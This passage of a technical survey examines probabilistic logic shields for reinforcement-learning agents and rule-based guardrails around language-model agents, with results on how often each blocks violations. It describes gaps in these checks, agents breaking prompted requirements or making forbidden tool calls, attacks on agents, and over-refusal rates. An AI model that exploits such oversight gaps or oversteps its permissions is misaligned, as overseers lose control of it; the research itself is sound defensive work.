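| Semantic loss | No | Yes | The network's outputs |
| DeepProbLog | Yes, to derive conclusions | No conclusion can contradict the program, but actions can unless it controls them | Network outputs, rules and proofs |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Yes, to filter outputs | No | Network outputs, the rule, and the distribution before and after filtering |

Building a rule into the architecture has drawbacks that partly explain why engineers still use training penalties. The system has to evaluate the rule every time it produces an output, whereas a network trained with semantic loss runs at its usual speed. Xu and colleagues note that for some rules, constructing an exact circuit is hard in theory. Both methods face this problem, but semantic loss faces it only in training. A built-in rule also applies in situations where it is wrong. For example, a car that can never cross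 a solid white line will not cross one to avoid a child. A network trained with a penalty for crossing might cross if its training data contained similar emergencies, but nobody could confirm this by reading the rule.

Designers can also have the system check each output of a network trained with a penalty against the rule before using it. On the grid puzzle, this check would have caught the 30% of answers that were not valid paths. The system would then need a fallback, such as querying the network again or choosing the nearest valid path, and an agent in traffic would need that fallback immediately.

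## How does a probabilistic logic shield constrain an agent?

The first shields for reinforcement learning either allowed the action an agent proposed or replaced it with a permitted one. Probabilistic logic shields instead change how likely the agent is to choose each action, which lets them use a perception network's uncertain outputs directly. This makes the agent safer according to the shield's estimate, but a dangerous action can still be the agent's most likely choice.

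### Shields that reject actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from written rules and a rough model of the environment. In one example, an agent learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing its inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second and out at up to 1. To compute the shield, the software treats control as a game against an environment that does the worst thing the model allows. It finds every situation from which the agent can still keep the rules, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those situations.

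The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The rules don't include the number 93, so an overseer who reads them learns what the shield has to achieve but must repeat the calculation to find out when it will block the valve from opening.

A shielded agent never breaks a rule if the model is right. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never hit a wall with the shield on, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training because a shielded agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

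This approach works less well when chance is involved. If a pedestrian might always step into the road, then every way of driving has some chance of ending in a collision, and a strict shield would leave the car parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action $a$ only if

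$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a')$$

where $\text{risk}(a)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after $a$, assuming the safest possible choices from then on. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

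The risk calculation assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the current step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad but permitted choices can therefore still break the rule with high probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. To adapt their argument, suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B, driving recklessly at either always causes a crash, and the rule tolerates a crash on at most half of all trips. A policy that is reckless at only one junction meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless at both always crashes. When the car arrives at A, the shield has no information about what the car would have done at B. Allowing recklessness at both junctions fails to enforce the limit, but blocking it at either one interferes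 with a policy that meets the limit. A limit on overall risk therefore does not determine a single correct list of permitted actions, and whoever builds the shield has to decide which acceptable behaviour to forbid.

These risk-based shields also require the probability that each action will lead to each outcome. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the agent trains. They start with a cautious shield and relax it as the estimates improve.

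### Reweighting the policy

The shield of Yang and colleagues needs no full model of the environment. It uses a ProbLog program that covers only what matters for safety. For the driving agent, the program contains the policy's action probabilities, a perception network's estimates of where the obstacles are, and rules about crashes:

```
0.1::do_nothing; 0.5::accelerate; 0.1::brake;
    0.1::go_left; 0.2::go_right.
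0.8::obstacle(front).  0.2::obstacle(left).  0.5::obstacle(right).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), accelerate.
crash :- obstacle(left), go_left.
crash :- obstacle(right), go_right.
safe :- not(crash).
```

The semicolons mean the car takes exactly one of the five actions. Under the second and third crash rules, turning into a blocked side always causes a crash.

From this program, ProbLog computes $P(\text{safe}|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. Accelerating has a crash risk of 0.72, as before, so its probability of being safe is 0.28. The safety of the whole policy is the average over its actions, weighted by how often it takes them:

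$$P_\pi(\text{safe}|s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)$$

The shielded policy $\pi^+$ multiplies each action's original probability by its safety and divides by this average:

$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\;\pi(a|s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)}$$

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
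| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Go left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Go right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.52, the safety of the original policy. The formula is Bayes' rule. In 100 moments like this one, the unshielded car would accelerate 50 times, 14 of those times without crashing. Over all five actions, 52 of the 100 moments would end without a crash. The shielded car chooses as if drawing at random from those 52, so it accelerates with probability 14/52, or 0.27.

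Shielding raises the policy's safety from 0.52 to 0.68. It can never lower it, because

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(\text{safe}|s,a)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(\text{safe}|s,a)} \;\ge\; P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$$

The inequality holds because an average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average. The gain is largest when the available actions differ a lot in safety, and the shield changes nothing if they are all equally risky.

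With a safety of 0.68, the car still crashes about one time in three. Accelerating remains its most likely action, with a 72% chance of a crash each time, although braking and doing nothing are perfectly safe under the same program. The shield of Jansen and colleagues would allow only those two actions for any $\delta$ above zero, because the lowest available risk is zero. The crash rules in the ProbLog program are easy to read, but they only make risky actions less likely and don't forbid them. Someone who took them as a ban on accelerating towards a likely obstacle would be wrong about more than a quarter of the car's choices.

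The shield's effect also depends on how much probability the network assigns to the dangerous action. If the original policy put 0.99 on accelerating and 0.01 on braking, the shielded car would still accelerate with probability 0.97. If the policy put probability 1 on accelerating, the shield would have no effect. The shield completely rules out only actions that have no chance of being safe. An overseer therefore needs both the rules and the network's action probabilities to predict the car's behaviour.

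A probabilistic shield has an advantage when perception is uncertain. A rejection shield needs definite facts, so its designers have to round the network's estimates. If the probability of an obstacle in front were 0.4, rounding would turn it into "no obstacle", and the car would accelerate half the time, with a 36% risk of crashing each time. The probabilistic shield would account for that risk, but would lower the probability of accelerating only from 0.5 to 0.46.

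A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), restates the formula unchanged and notes that rules covering several steps ahead can be cumbersome to write. *ProSh* (2025) also reweights the policy, but takes its safety estimates from a learned value function, so an overseer has no safety rules to read.

### Training through the shield

The numbers in the table apply to one fixed policy. In practice, the network keeps learning with the shield in place, which can remove much of the remaining danger.

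Yang and colleagues use policy-gradient training, which makes actions more probable when high rewards follow them. With a rejection shield, the shielded policy picks the actions, but training adjusts the network as though the unshielded policy had picked them. This mismatch can prevent training from finding the best policy, even if the shield has perfect information. ProbLog's circuits avoid the problem because they provide derivatives, so training can adjust the network to improve the shielded policy.

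Reward can still favour dangerous actions that the shield has left possible. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, which is the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues applied to the statement "the next state is safe":

$$L^s = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)$$

This loss is $-\log 0.68 \approx 0.39$ for the shielded car and $-\log 0.28 \approx 1.27$ for a policy certain to accelerate. The designer chooses a number $\alpha$ that sets how much the loss counts against reward. The program computes the safety of every available action, so the network can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it.

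Yang and colleagues prove that this training converges to an optimal policy if the shield has perfect safety information in every state. The car example doesn't meet this assumption, both because the obstacle estimates are uncertain and because the first crash rule gives a probability of 0.9 even when an obstacle is certainly there. The proof therefore doesn't cover the uncertain conditions that motivated the shield. "Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee actual safety if the program's rules or probabilities are wrong.

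### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three simple simulated environments. In Stars, an agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding fires that stay put. In Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing a car has to stay off the grass. Each environment had an easier and a harder setting, and the researchers trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The shields received the outputs of networks that had recognised fire or grass with over 99% accuracy in a separate test. The table gives the violations each agent accumulated over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between settings:

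| Setting | No shield | Rejection shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that the probabilistic logic shield led to 51.3% fewer violations than no shield and 24.5% fewer than the rejection shield, with slightly higher reward than either. The averages in the table imply a somewhat larger drop in violations relative to the unshielded agent, from 0.78 to about 0.33. The advantage over the rejection shield is large in Car Racing but modest in Pacman, where both shielded agents kept running into ghosts.

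The rejection shield did badly in Car Racing even with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues report that it caused 18% more violations than having no shield, which is a difference of 0.18 on the violation scale and a relative increase of about 31%. They attribute the result to inertia. The sensors detect where the grass is but not the car's speed, so an action that the shield approves can still carry the car off the track. An agent that relies completely on such a shield has little chance to learn what the shield misses.

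Other experiments measured how much the shield and the safety loss each contributed. In Stars and Pacman, training only through the shield led to fewer violations than training only with the safety loss. In Car Racing, where the rules omitted the car's speed, the safety loss did better. Using both led to the fewest violations on average. But giving safety more weight did not always make the agents safer. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 increased violations and reduced reward in all six settings.

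These test environments are small by 2026 standards, and the violation counts include mistakes the agents made while exploring early in training. The results show that the method can train safer agents on such tasks, but they are a poor guide to how often a fully trained agent would break a rule.

### Shields for several agents

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave each agent in a group its own ProbLog shield. They define "safe" as complying with whatever the program specifies, including social norms. Each agent is at least as safe as it would be without a shield, as estimated by its own shield. As with a single agent, this guarantees an improvement on average but does not guarantee that every step is safe.

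One test used the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 2 to whoever hunts it. The stag is worth 5 to each player if both hunt it, but a player who hunts it alone is penalized. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned about 2 per round. Agents whose shield rated hunting hares as unsafe cooperated every time and earned 5. This was inevitable because the rule left them only one action. The result was also inevitable in the centipede game, in which players either let a shared pot grow or stop and take the larger share. The shield forbade stopping, so every game ran to the end.

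A version of the stag hunt on a 5-by-5 grid is more informative because agents have to find the stag and arrive together. Chatterji and Acar compared two shields, averaging over five seeds. The weak shield applied only when both agents were next to the stag, and directed them to hunt it. The strong shield also directed each agent to walk towards the stag and wait there for its partner.

| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
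|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught per episode | 0.09 | 12.8 | 77.3 |
| Reward per episode | 13.7 | 68.5 | 386.9 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

The strong shield worked much better, but it is closer to a plan for catching stags than to a limit on behaviour. Writing it required already knowing a good strategy. With either shield, agents also incurred roughly double the penalties for hunting alone, or more, because agents that try to cooperate sometimes reach the stag at the wrong moment.

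Shields can also affect agents that don't have them. In a game where five players choose whether to pay into a shared pot, Chatterji and Acar used shields to force some of the agents to contribute. When all five shared one neural network, the unshielded agents contributed more too, even in versions of the game where contributing lowered their reward, because training had carried the shielded agents' behaviour into the shared weights. Cooperation spread without a shield on every agent, but an overseer could not trace an unshielded agent's contribution to a rule that applied to it.

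The shields did not always help. In a single-agent task, which was to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the middle of the screen, adding a shield to agents trained with Q-learning made no significant difference to safety, which was already high.

### The Constitutional Controller

In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) used probabilistic logic to steer a real drone. It flew back and forth between two landing pads in a test area with coloured blocks. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, stay more than 0.1 metres from yellow ones, and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. An image-recognition network located the blocks, and the logic program computed the probability that all three rules held at each position and speed.

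The controller uses these probabilities to plan a route, instead of checking actions one at a time. It chooses the path with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{path}} \Big( -\alpha \log P(\text{rules hold at } x) + \beta \cdot \text{time}(x) \Big)$$

In the experiment, $\alpha$ was 2 and $\beta$ was 1, so a point where the rules hold with probability 0.8 adds about 0.45 to the cost, the same as 0.45 units of travel time. The drone will cross such a point if a detour would add more time than that. As with the shielded car, only points where a violation is certain are ruled out completely, so an overseer has to know the weights as well as the rules to predict which risks the drone will take.

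A drone doesn't fly exactly where its planner sends it, and the error depends on its speed and heading. Kohaut and colleagues trained a neural network on test flights to predict the spread of these errors, which they call the agent's "self-doubt". The planner then averages compliance over the places the drone might be. A point just outside the safety margin of a yellow block may therefore be fine at low speed but too risky at high speed.

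The team compared the Constitutional Controller with an earlier planner that had the same rules and map but no model of the drone's errors. Each made 45 flights, 15 at each of three speeds. The earlier planner always took the short route between the yellow blocks, and crashed in 11 of its 15 flights at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller switched to safer routes at higher speeds and never crashed. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down over the green blocks and sped up afterwards.

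Both planners had the same rules, so the difference in their results came from the learned error model. That model is a neural network, which an overseer can't read as a rule. But it predicts something measurable, so an overseer can compare its predictions with the drone's flight logs.

### Checking the shields by reading them

Most of these shields are short enough to read in a few minutes, and reading them can reveal problems. The Car Racing program of Yang and colleagues has two rules. Under the first, turning left or accelerating is unsafe if there is grass on the left but not on the right. The second is its mirror image. The program also includes a sensor for grass straight ahead, but neither rule uses it. If there is grass on both sides, neither rule applies and every action counts as safe. A reader can find these gaps without knowing about the neural network, and could fix them by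 adding a line or two.

Other problems take some arithmetic to find. Chatterji and Acar wrote another shield for the stag hunt, meant to make agents hunt the stag 60% of the time and the hare 40%. It records the agent's last 50 choices and treats each action as riskier the further its frequency is from the target. Suppose an agent has hunted the stag only 20% of the time. The stag's frequency is then 0.4 below its target and the hare's is 0.4 above. With two actions, the differences are always the same size, so they cancel in the shielding formula and the policy doesn't change. Yet the trained agents hunted the stag 58% of the time, close to the target, which the printed program does not explain. The code used in the experiments may have been different, since the main text mentions normalising the differences but gives no formula.

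Researchers often present readability as a strength of these systems. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues describe the policies that agents learn with logic shields in the game MiniHack as "safe and interpretable". But Yang and colleagues, Chatterji and Acar, and Kohaut and colleagues measured only how the agents behaved. None reports asking people to read a shield and then predict the agent's actions or find a fault in its rules. A simple test would be to have people read the car program's rules and estimate how often the shielded car will accelerate. Anyone who takes the rules as prohibitions will probably guess far below 27%.

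## Do rule layers work around language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text and making tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to do something, such as cancel a flight. The shields for driving agents adjusted the probability of each of five actions, but a language model can write any number of different responses, so nobody can compute the safety of each one in advance. Engineers instead add a check, called a guardrail, that examines each proposed response or tool call before it takes effect. Guardrails made of explicit rules work well when software can look up the relevant facts in a database. They are less dependable when another model has to judge the facts, which is also when probabilities become relevant.

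### PL-Guard and uncertain facts

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts ProbLog rules around a chat model. In its design, a language model turns a written policy into predicates and rules once, at the start. For the experiments, though, the researchers wrote the rules themselves with help from GPT-5.5. One rule labels a response unsafe if the request concerns weapons and the response gives steps to follow. Another labels a response an over-refusal if the request uses a figure of speech and the model refuses.

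Each user request then goes through four steps:

1. The chat model drafts a response.
2. For each predicate, a language model reads the request and the draft and judges whether the predicate is true. PL-Guard takes the probabilities $q^T$ and $q^F$ that the model gives to the words "True" and "False" as its next word, and sets the predicate's probability to $q^T/(q^T+q^F)$.
3. ProbLog uses these numbers as probabilistic facts and computes the probability of each rule.
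4. If the most probable unsafe-response rule is above 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if the most probable over-refusal rule is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If neither is, it recommends keeping the draft. The chat model then writes the final response with this recommendation in its prompt.

PL-Guard bases its recommendation on the strongest single rule so that many weak ones cannot add up to a refusal. The chat model can ignore this recommendation, so the rules are not strictly binding.

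In one test, the chat model refused to answer a prompt about how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard gave probability 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product, which an overseer can check with a calculator, is about 0.54. This is the probability of an over-refusal, so PL-Guard recommended answering.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts (many of which sound dangerous) and 200 unsafe ones. All the methods used Phi-3, a fairly small model from 2024, and a separate model scored the final responses.

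| Method | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully | Safe prompts refused | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 |
| Written policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 |

The model judge reads the whole written policy and gives a verdict on the draft. PL-Guard allowed 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. That may be a good trade where harmful answers do serious damage, but the judge made fewer mistakes overall, 25 against 37. The experiment used only one threshold, so we can't tell whether PL-Guard is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or is simply stricter.

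Making the rules more detailed, by going from 4 predicates to 16, reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Going from 16 to 24 changed neither rate.

The strongest argument for PL-Guard is that its trace helps locate the error when it fails. One test prompt was a question about how to obtain another person's official record. The model gave probability 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the response is harmful", so ProbLog calculated a 0.006 probability of an unsafe response and PL-Guard kept the draft. The final response directed the user to the right government office. XSTest labels the prompt unsafe, so this counted as a failure, although Chatterji and colleagues point out that sending someone to an official channel is arguably fine. If the label is right, the rules were applied correctly to wrong inputs. Based on the trace, a possible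 repair is to add predicates for other people's records and for whether the user has permission to see them. But the trace doesn't explain why the model gave the request a score of 0.060, and an overseer can recognize that score as a mistake only by already knowing the right answer.

### ShieldAgent and weighted rules

In PL-Guard the facts are uncertain and the rules are fixed. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, did the opposite. Their guardrail watches an agent that uses websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as a company handbook, rewrites vague ones and merges duplicates, and human experts can then correct the result. When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting data, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It uses search tools and small checking models to decide whether each predicate is true or false, and tests each rule. A Markov logic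 network then combines the rules, and the action passes if

$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{do not act}) \ge \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, an action passes when the rules that hold if the agent acts have at least as much total weight as the rules that hold if it does not. One rule can therefore outweigh another, as with the late driver at an obstacle. For example, the agent could post private data because a rule in favour of posting what the user asked for outweighs the rule against posting private data. The report would then list a broken rule beside a verdict of "safe", so an overseer can't treat every rule in the list as a prohibition.

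Chen and colleagues learn the weights from labelled examples. They argue that some extracted rules are inaccurate or matter less than others, and that enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. On their own benchmark of attacked web agents, a baseline that asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and blocked on any violation gave false alarms in 15% to 18% of safe cases, compared with 4% to 6% for ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent's verdicts were right about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the baseline. ShieldAgent also has better tools and refined rules, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

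ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. GPT-4o, given the complete written policy at once, identified 31.5%, even though about three quarters of its overall verdicts were right. This is the most important result for auditing, because an overseer relying on GPT-4o would often have received a correct verdict without the correct reason.

Detecting violations did not always prevent them. On the code-hosting site GitLab, ShieldAgent's feedback raised the share of successful tasks that followed the rules from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule.

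### ProbGuard and likely futures

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities to predict violations. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates describe the robot's situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Wang and colleagues record the agent's runs and count how often each combination of predicate values follows another. With the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, for example, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

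These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. From it, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows some of the results for simulated household tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
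|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn if probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop if it is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings worked better on both measures than stopping the agent at the looser threshold. Stopping it at the stricter threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mostly because the agent rarely finished anything.

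Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, where it gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which every safe drive also set off an alarm.

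An overseer can read ProbGuard's predicates and its definition of "unsafe", but the probabilities only summarise how the agent has behaved so far. A new model or a new prompt could make them wrong without any change to the rules. The probabilities are also rough, because each chain came from 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that formally guaranteeing their accuracy would take at least 185 runs, and in some cases many thousands.

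### Rules that need no probabilities

Many rules for business agents are much simpler. For example, an airline's agent should not cancel another customer's ticket, and a line of code can check whether the customer making the request owns the ticket. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much such checks could enforce.

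In an initial set of 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are safe or secure, 61% gave the agent no written requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. The other 15% were the only ones with a requirement that anyone could verify from a record of the agent's actions. This is a problem for every method in this section, because they all need rules to apply.

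The researchers then analysed requirements for three agents that handled customer service, car controls and medical records. The medical benchmark had no suitable rules, so language models generated some. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For 88 of those 93 (95%), a simple check was enough, such as validating a tool call's details or showing a fixed confirmation screen. The other five needed more complex methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

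The remaining 33 mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. One example is a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Engineers could easily block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block it when a customer asks for "some money back".

Hong and colleagues put their checks around agents running GPT-5. Without the checks, the agents broke an enforceable requirement in 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks, even though the requirements were in their prompts. They did so in 62% of medical tasks designed to provoke violations. The checks reduced all of these rates to zero, which was inevitable because the same code counted and blocked violations. The checks also did not make the agents less useful, which is a more informative result. Task success rose from 59% to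 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records, and was nearly unchanged for customer service. This is probably because a blocked agent received an error message explaining which requirement it had broken, and could try something else.

Code that checks rules can also have bugs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this in *LEANGUARD* by writing their guardrail in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no necessary fact is missing. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the logical meaning of its rules. The facts come from the company's database and a record of the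 customer's confirmations, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

In tests with five models on customer-service tasks, agents without the LeanGuard guardrail made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard, none took effect. When LeanGuard told the agent which rule had blocked a call, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the guardrail, a difference small enough to be chance. An overseer can also see in the log which rule blocked each call and the facts behind the denial.

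Results under attack depended heavily on the agent's permissions. When attackers gave agents malicious instructions directly, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had read-only permission in this test, which also blocked much of their legitimate work, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changing anything, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no drop in success on ordinary tasks. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop a medical agent from writing dangerous advice.

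### When probabilities help

If a fact can be looked up in a database, its probability is 0 or 1, and a ProbLog rule gives the same answer as an ordinary "if" statement. Probabilities can therefore make a difference only when a fact requires judgement, when rules conflict, or when the danger is in the future. Each of these cases can also be handled by a simpler method.

For facts that take judgement, a system can round each answer to yes or no before applying the rules. Chatterji and colleagues did not compare PL-Guard with such a version. In both of the traces described above, rounding would have led to the same conclusion about over-refusal. The two approaches differ when the model is unsure. Suppose it gives probability 0.65 to "the request is harmful" and 0.65 to "the response is harmful". ProbLog multiplies these to get 0.42, which is below the threshold, so PL-Guard keeps the response.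 After rounding, both facts would be true and the system would refuse. A safety team would probably not expect the probabilistic version to be more permissive here.

The multiplication also assumes that the two facts are independent, but harmful responses mostly follow harmful requests, so the true figure could be close to 0.65. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated, so predicates scored at 0.65 may not be true 65% of the time.

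Rule layers can work well with yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks a written policy into narrow questions for small models and combines the answers with ordinary code. With the weakest model tested, this raised accuracy on four tasks from 0.38–0.60 to 0.78–0.87. Large reasoning models given the whole written policy were often slightly more accurate, but less consistent. On one task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs for 37% of cases, while two open models running SCOPE's program did so for 5% to 7%. As with PL-Guard, an overseer can trace each verdict to particular answers. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking separate questions and combining the answers by explicit rules, and doesn't depend on probabilities.

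A system can resolve conflicts between rules with a fixed order of priority instead of weights. In LeanGuard, a permission can never override a requirement or a prohibition, and a reader can learn that once and apply it to every rule. Weights are more flexible, which is useful if some rules are unreliable, but a reader has to add them up.

Engineers can often handle future dangers by building a margin into the rule. For example, a rule could require the robot to return to the kitchen after eight minutes. A learned prediction is more useful in traffic, where no single threshold marks when a collision becomes likely.

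Probabilities are most valuable when people use them to decide how to handle cases, instead of seeing only a final yes or no. A company could send cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, or set a lower threshold for weapons than for rudeness. Both uses require calibrated scores.

### Turning written policies into rules

All of these systems need someone to translate a written policy into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this labour has historically limited the use of formal methods. Language models have made the first draft cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules that the software accepted, and only two needed a second attempt. Each policy cost \$0.028 to translate, compared with an estimated \$11 for a software engineer to write a rule.

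A rule that the software accepts can still be wrong. The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate English statements into Lean. Its own agent produced valid Lean in 87.2% of cases but expressed the original statement in only 57.7%. Newer models seem to make fewer such errors, but the gap is a good reason to check a rule's meaning separately from whether the software accepts it.

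Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a 26-billion-parameter model extract rules for agents from customer-service policies and found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first, but the draft rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got started. Another draft required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. A larger, more capable model also produced defective rules, though fewer.

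Simple programs can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools, and this is more reliable than asking another model to look. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) planted structural faults in sets of rules, and automatic checks found all of them. When there were 64 rules, language models reviewing equivalent code and prompts noticed in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases that a rule could never apply.

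Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the rule still runs without errors. In the NOMOS experiments, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations through the rules. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A replay can reveal a rule that blocks too much, but it is less suited to finding requirements the model left out. Such omissions may be common. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier system, AgentSpec, whose generated rules had about 96% precision but only 71% recall.

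Researchers have proposed several ways to compare rules with the original text:

- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) numbers every requirement and checks that some rule covers it. A model that sees only the rule then translates it back into English, and the system compares the result with the original sentence.
- Mazza and Levi have a model invent cases where the rules and the written policy are likely to disagree. A stronger model decides each case, and the system revises the rules to match. Leaving out these invented cases reduced accuracy on three of four tasks.

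In both methods a language model interprets the written policy, so a misreading it makes consistently could pass every check. Mazza and Levi say that the correctness of their programs depends on the stronger model's reading. LeanGuard has the same weakness. A model drafted its 45 customer-service rules and people corrected them by hand, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that LeanGuard's proofs would not catch a mistake in that step.

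Translation can also weaken a rule without anyone noticing. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for car assistants in which a model turns sentences such as "close the windows when the air conditioning comes on" into automatic actions. If the software can't validate the details of an action, it drops the action and keeps the rule as advice to the agent. This avoids faulty commands, but the software may then enforce only one of two rules that look equally strict in the written policy, so an overseer needs a list of the rules it enforces.

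Language models have therefore removed most of the work of writing rules, but less of the work of making sure they are right. In the NOMOS tests, the generated airline rules reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed something, and did not do significantly worse than 16 handwritten rules. But people still had to define the predicates for each type of business and program the test for each predicate. Someone also has to review the finished rules. *interwhen* (2026), which generates checking code from written policies, notes that this review takes expertise and is especially hard when there are many rules. Software can help reviewers too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of one task from 39% to 93% by showing them a description of what the rules allowed.

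## Can an agent's goals, and not only its limits, be written as programs?

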